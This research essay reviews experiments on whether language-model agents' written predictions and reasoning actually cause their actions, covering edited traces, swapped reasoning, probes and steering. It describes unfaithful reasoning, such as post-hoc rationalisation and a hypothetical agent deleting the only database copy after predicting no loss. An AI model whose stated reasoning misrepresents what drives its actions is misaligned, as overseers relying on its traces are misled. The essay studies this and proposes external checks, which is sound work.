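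The failure rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. These figures are rough, because the overall rate of 77% is based on only 30 traces, although the study describes a set of 500 questions. They are also hard to interpret, because the agent rewrote the steps after the false one and could correct it. In one case, the agent had to start from the claim that humans do not cause global warming, and it still gave almost its original answer. It could therefore do without the step that was replaced, but its original reasoning may still have led it to the original answer. The agent also only answered questions in these tests and took no actions in an environment.

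*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the intermediate step fully determines the result, so every edit to that step has one correct consequence. In one task, which is close to outcome prediction, the model reads a short program, writes down the value of each variable as the program runs, and then gives the output. The researchers changed one of these values, or corrected it if it was wrong, and checked whether the output changed to match. In another task, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points.

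The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's final answer matched its own intermediate step and the percentage in which it matched an edited version of that step.

| Model | Program, own steps | Program, edited steps | Grading, own checklist | Grading, edited checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 35 | 63 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 47 | 70 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 | 27 | 85 | 86 |
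| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 17 | 83 | 83 |

These models followed edited checklists at least as well as their own, but mostly ignored edits to the program's values, and the largest model ignored them most. This is probably because a strong model can work out the output directly from the code but needs the checklist to calculate the grade. Similarly, an agent with a clear file listing in its context may disregard a false prediction about free space because it can add up the file sizes again.

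Across the twelve models, answers followed an edit more often when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. Giving an agent a false prediction may therefore do more harm than giving it a corrected one does good. Somov and colleagues ran these tests with Qwen3's thinking traces switched off, and models that reason at length may behave differently.

### Swapping an agent's reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran similar tests on agents that act. The agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files and has to archive every unlocked file without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background program switches the lock on one of the files. It announces which file it switched but not whether that file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history.

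Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both did much better when they reasoned before each command. To find out why, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved situations per model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows the percentage of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47 | 40 |
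| Reasoning written in another episode | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of every file's lock | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

The dots show that extra text alone did not help. More surprisingly, the correct table helped much less than the model's own reasoning. The agent often moved a file that the table listed as locked, so an agent can have a true statement about the world right before it acts and still not take it into account. The same may apply to a true prediction.

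Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 and 41). Neither model moved the locked file when it kept the reasoning from the locked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision in at most two pairs.

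The result was less general when the lock had switched once and the agent had to keep track of it. Swapped reasoning still led Qwen3-8B to move the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap made little difference (12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7).

Next, the researchers kept the model's own reasoning but reversed its explicit statements about the lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or vice versa. They could do this in 337 traces across the two models and both versions of the history. The edit made the agents less sure about the lock when asked, but it changed whether they moved the file in only one pair.

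One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)" further down. The agent followed that conclusion and left the file alone. The edit also missed statements that used a pronoun, such as "it's unlocked", so some traces still contained the original fact.

### What this means for one prediction in a long trace

A stated prediction is usually one sentence among many in a trace. In the two experiments on locks, the swap shows that a whole trace can control the action, but not which sentence is responsible. The small edit shows that a finished trace can keep its effect after one of its premises has changed.

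The original prediction may have led to the agent's plan even if changing the prediction afterward doesn't change the action. Suppose the agent predicts that deleting the archives will lose nothing, concludes that deletion is safe, and writes a plan to delete them. If a researcher then changes the prediction to "this will destroy the only copy" but leaves the plan in place, the agent may well carry it out. To test whether the original prediction led to the plan, the researcher would have to change the prediction, remove everything after it, and have the agent write a new conclusion.

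A prediction that is no longer true can also mislead an agent if it stays in the context, especially when the agent acts without reasoning again. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of these cases when it had the note and did not reason again, compared with 10 without the note. When it had the note and reasoned again, it moved the file in 21.

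### Preferences that form before the text

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the remaining test, reading the agent's preference while it is still reasoning. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid with walls. The researchers interrupted each reasoning trace at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately.

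The model's average probability for the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence announcing the model's choice, and the preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. A prediction written late in such a trace will therefore often describe a move the agent already prefers.

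But the model's preference changed six times on average before settling, and an earlier prediction may have caused some of these changes. Even when the model gave the final move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again later in the trace.

For 46 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six questions about its current situation at many points in the trace, such as whether it had the key or whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, and only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Correcting errors about the current state therefore explains few of the changes in move, although the questions did not cover everything that might matter, such as which route is shorter.

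Edits to the text had far stronger effects. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. When they added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time if it had originally given its final move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability had been 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

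The added sentence may have had a stronger effect here than the handwritten sentences in *Thought Branches* and the edited lock statements because Okcu and colleagues made the model choose immediately after it, with no chance to reconsider. Their sentence also named the move to make, while the lock statements gave only a fact. Text seems to influence the action most when it specifies what to do and comes right before the choice. An outcome prediction describes what will happen, so the model probably needs a further step of reasoning before the prediction affects its action. The evidence for this comes from small models in simple environments.

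Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probes had an AUROC above 0.90 before the model had written anything, including its reasoning. This does not prove that the model had already decided, because when a request plainly needs a tool, an observer can predict the choice even if the model still has to reason its way to it.

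The researchers therefore changed the preference itself by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases when the models wrote a thinking trace, and the reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music, but with the pattern added, it reasoned that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

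That is how a trace would look if the model had already chosen its action and the choice shaped the explanation. But the researchers applied the pattern throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the pattern may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a similar probe to guide tool use. If the probe indicates that a tool is necessary, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence to that effect, which influences whether the model calls the tool.

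### Altering only the outcome prediction

Several studies have taken working agents that predict images or internal states and changed only the predictions. The game-playing agent Agima, for example, nearly always failed when blank images replaced its predicted ones.

In robotics, *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements and also predicts future states in an internal format. Hiding those predictions while the robot worked lowered its success rate from 97.4% to 93.1%, so the predictions had some influence, but the robot could mostly manage without them. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) compares separately trained robots with and without access to a generated video of the future. Access helped by about 15% in unfamiliar conditions and did slight harm on a familiar benchmark. Such comparisons can't show whether the video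 affects an action at the time, so the paper also describes tests in which the video was corrupted or its parts reordered while everything else stayed fixed.

Written reasoning had no detectable effect on success in another robot system. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the robot succeeded 89% of the time with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Reversing the action chosen in the reasoning changed the gripper's command less often than replacing the reasoning with gibberish did. A robot can therefore produce sensible reasoning that its movements do not depend on.

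In the closest experiment on text agents, Chen and Chen swapped predictions between candidate actions, which led to worse choices. But in that experiment, a program passed the predictions to a scorer and asked it to judge them. Agents with more freedom can disregard even accurate predictions, as Qian and colleagues found when agents overrode a simulator's results.

Nobody seems to have changed only the written predictions of a text agent that predicts outcomes before acting throughout a task. Such an experiment would need false predictions that the agent could plausibly have written, and a control that changes a prediction's wording but not its meaning. It would also need to compare keeping the agent's later reasoning with having the agent generate it again after the change. Without this experiment, it is unclear whether the gains from requiring predictions come from their content or just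 from the extra reasoning that the requirement prompts.

### Useful predictions that explain little

A prediction can be useful without being faithful. Suppose the agent chooses the delete command and only then predicts that it will free 60 gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes become free, a program that checks the disk against the prediction will still detect the mismatch and can stop the agent before its next command. This check requires an accurate and specific prediction, whether or not the agent used it to choose the command. The batched agents of Zhu and colleagues rely on this kind of check.

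An agent's stated prediction is poor evidence of why it acted. An agent might predict that "nothing will be lost" and then run a command that destroys the only copy of a database. A correct prediction would have stopped it only if its predictions drove its actions. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which a model walked into a wall although, when they asked it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases were picked from failures, so they can't show how common this is, but they show that a correct belief about an obstacle does not always prevent the action. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards may not help, since models often describe their own behaviour poorly.

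Whether predictions drive actions also affects which remedy will work. If they do, more accurate predictions should prevent some errors by themselves. If they don't, more accurate predictions may not change what the agent does unless something outside the model acts on them.

A developer can make the action depend on the stated prediction. When Somov and colleagues had models pass their intermediate steps to a program that calculated the final answer, the gap between how often the models followed their own steps and how often they followed edited ones mostly fell below three percentage points. Stronger instructions to trust the edited steps had given small and inconsistent improvements. Before an agent deletes backups, it could submit a list of the files it expects to lose, and a program could refuse to run the command if any file on the list has no second copy. The deletion would then depend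 on the prediction, even if the agent had decided to delete the files before writing it. The program should also compare the list with the files that the command matches, in case the agent left some out.
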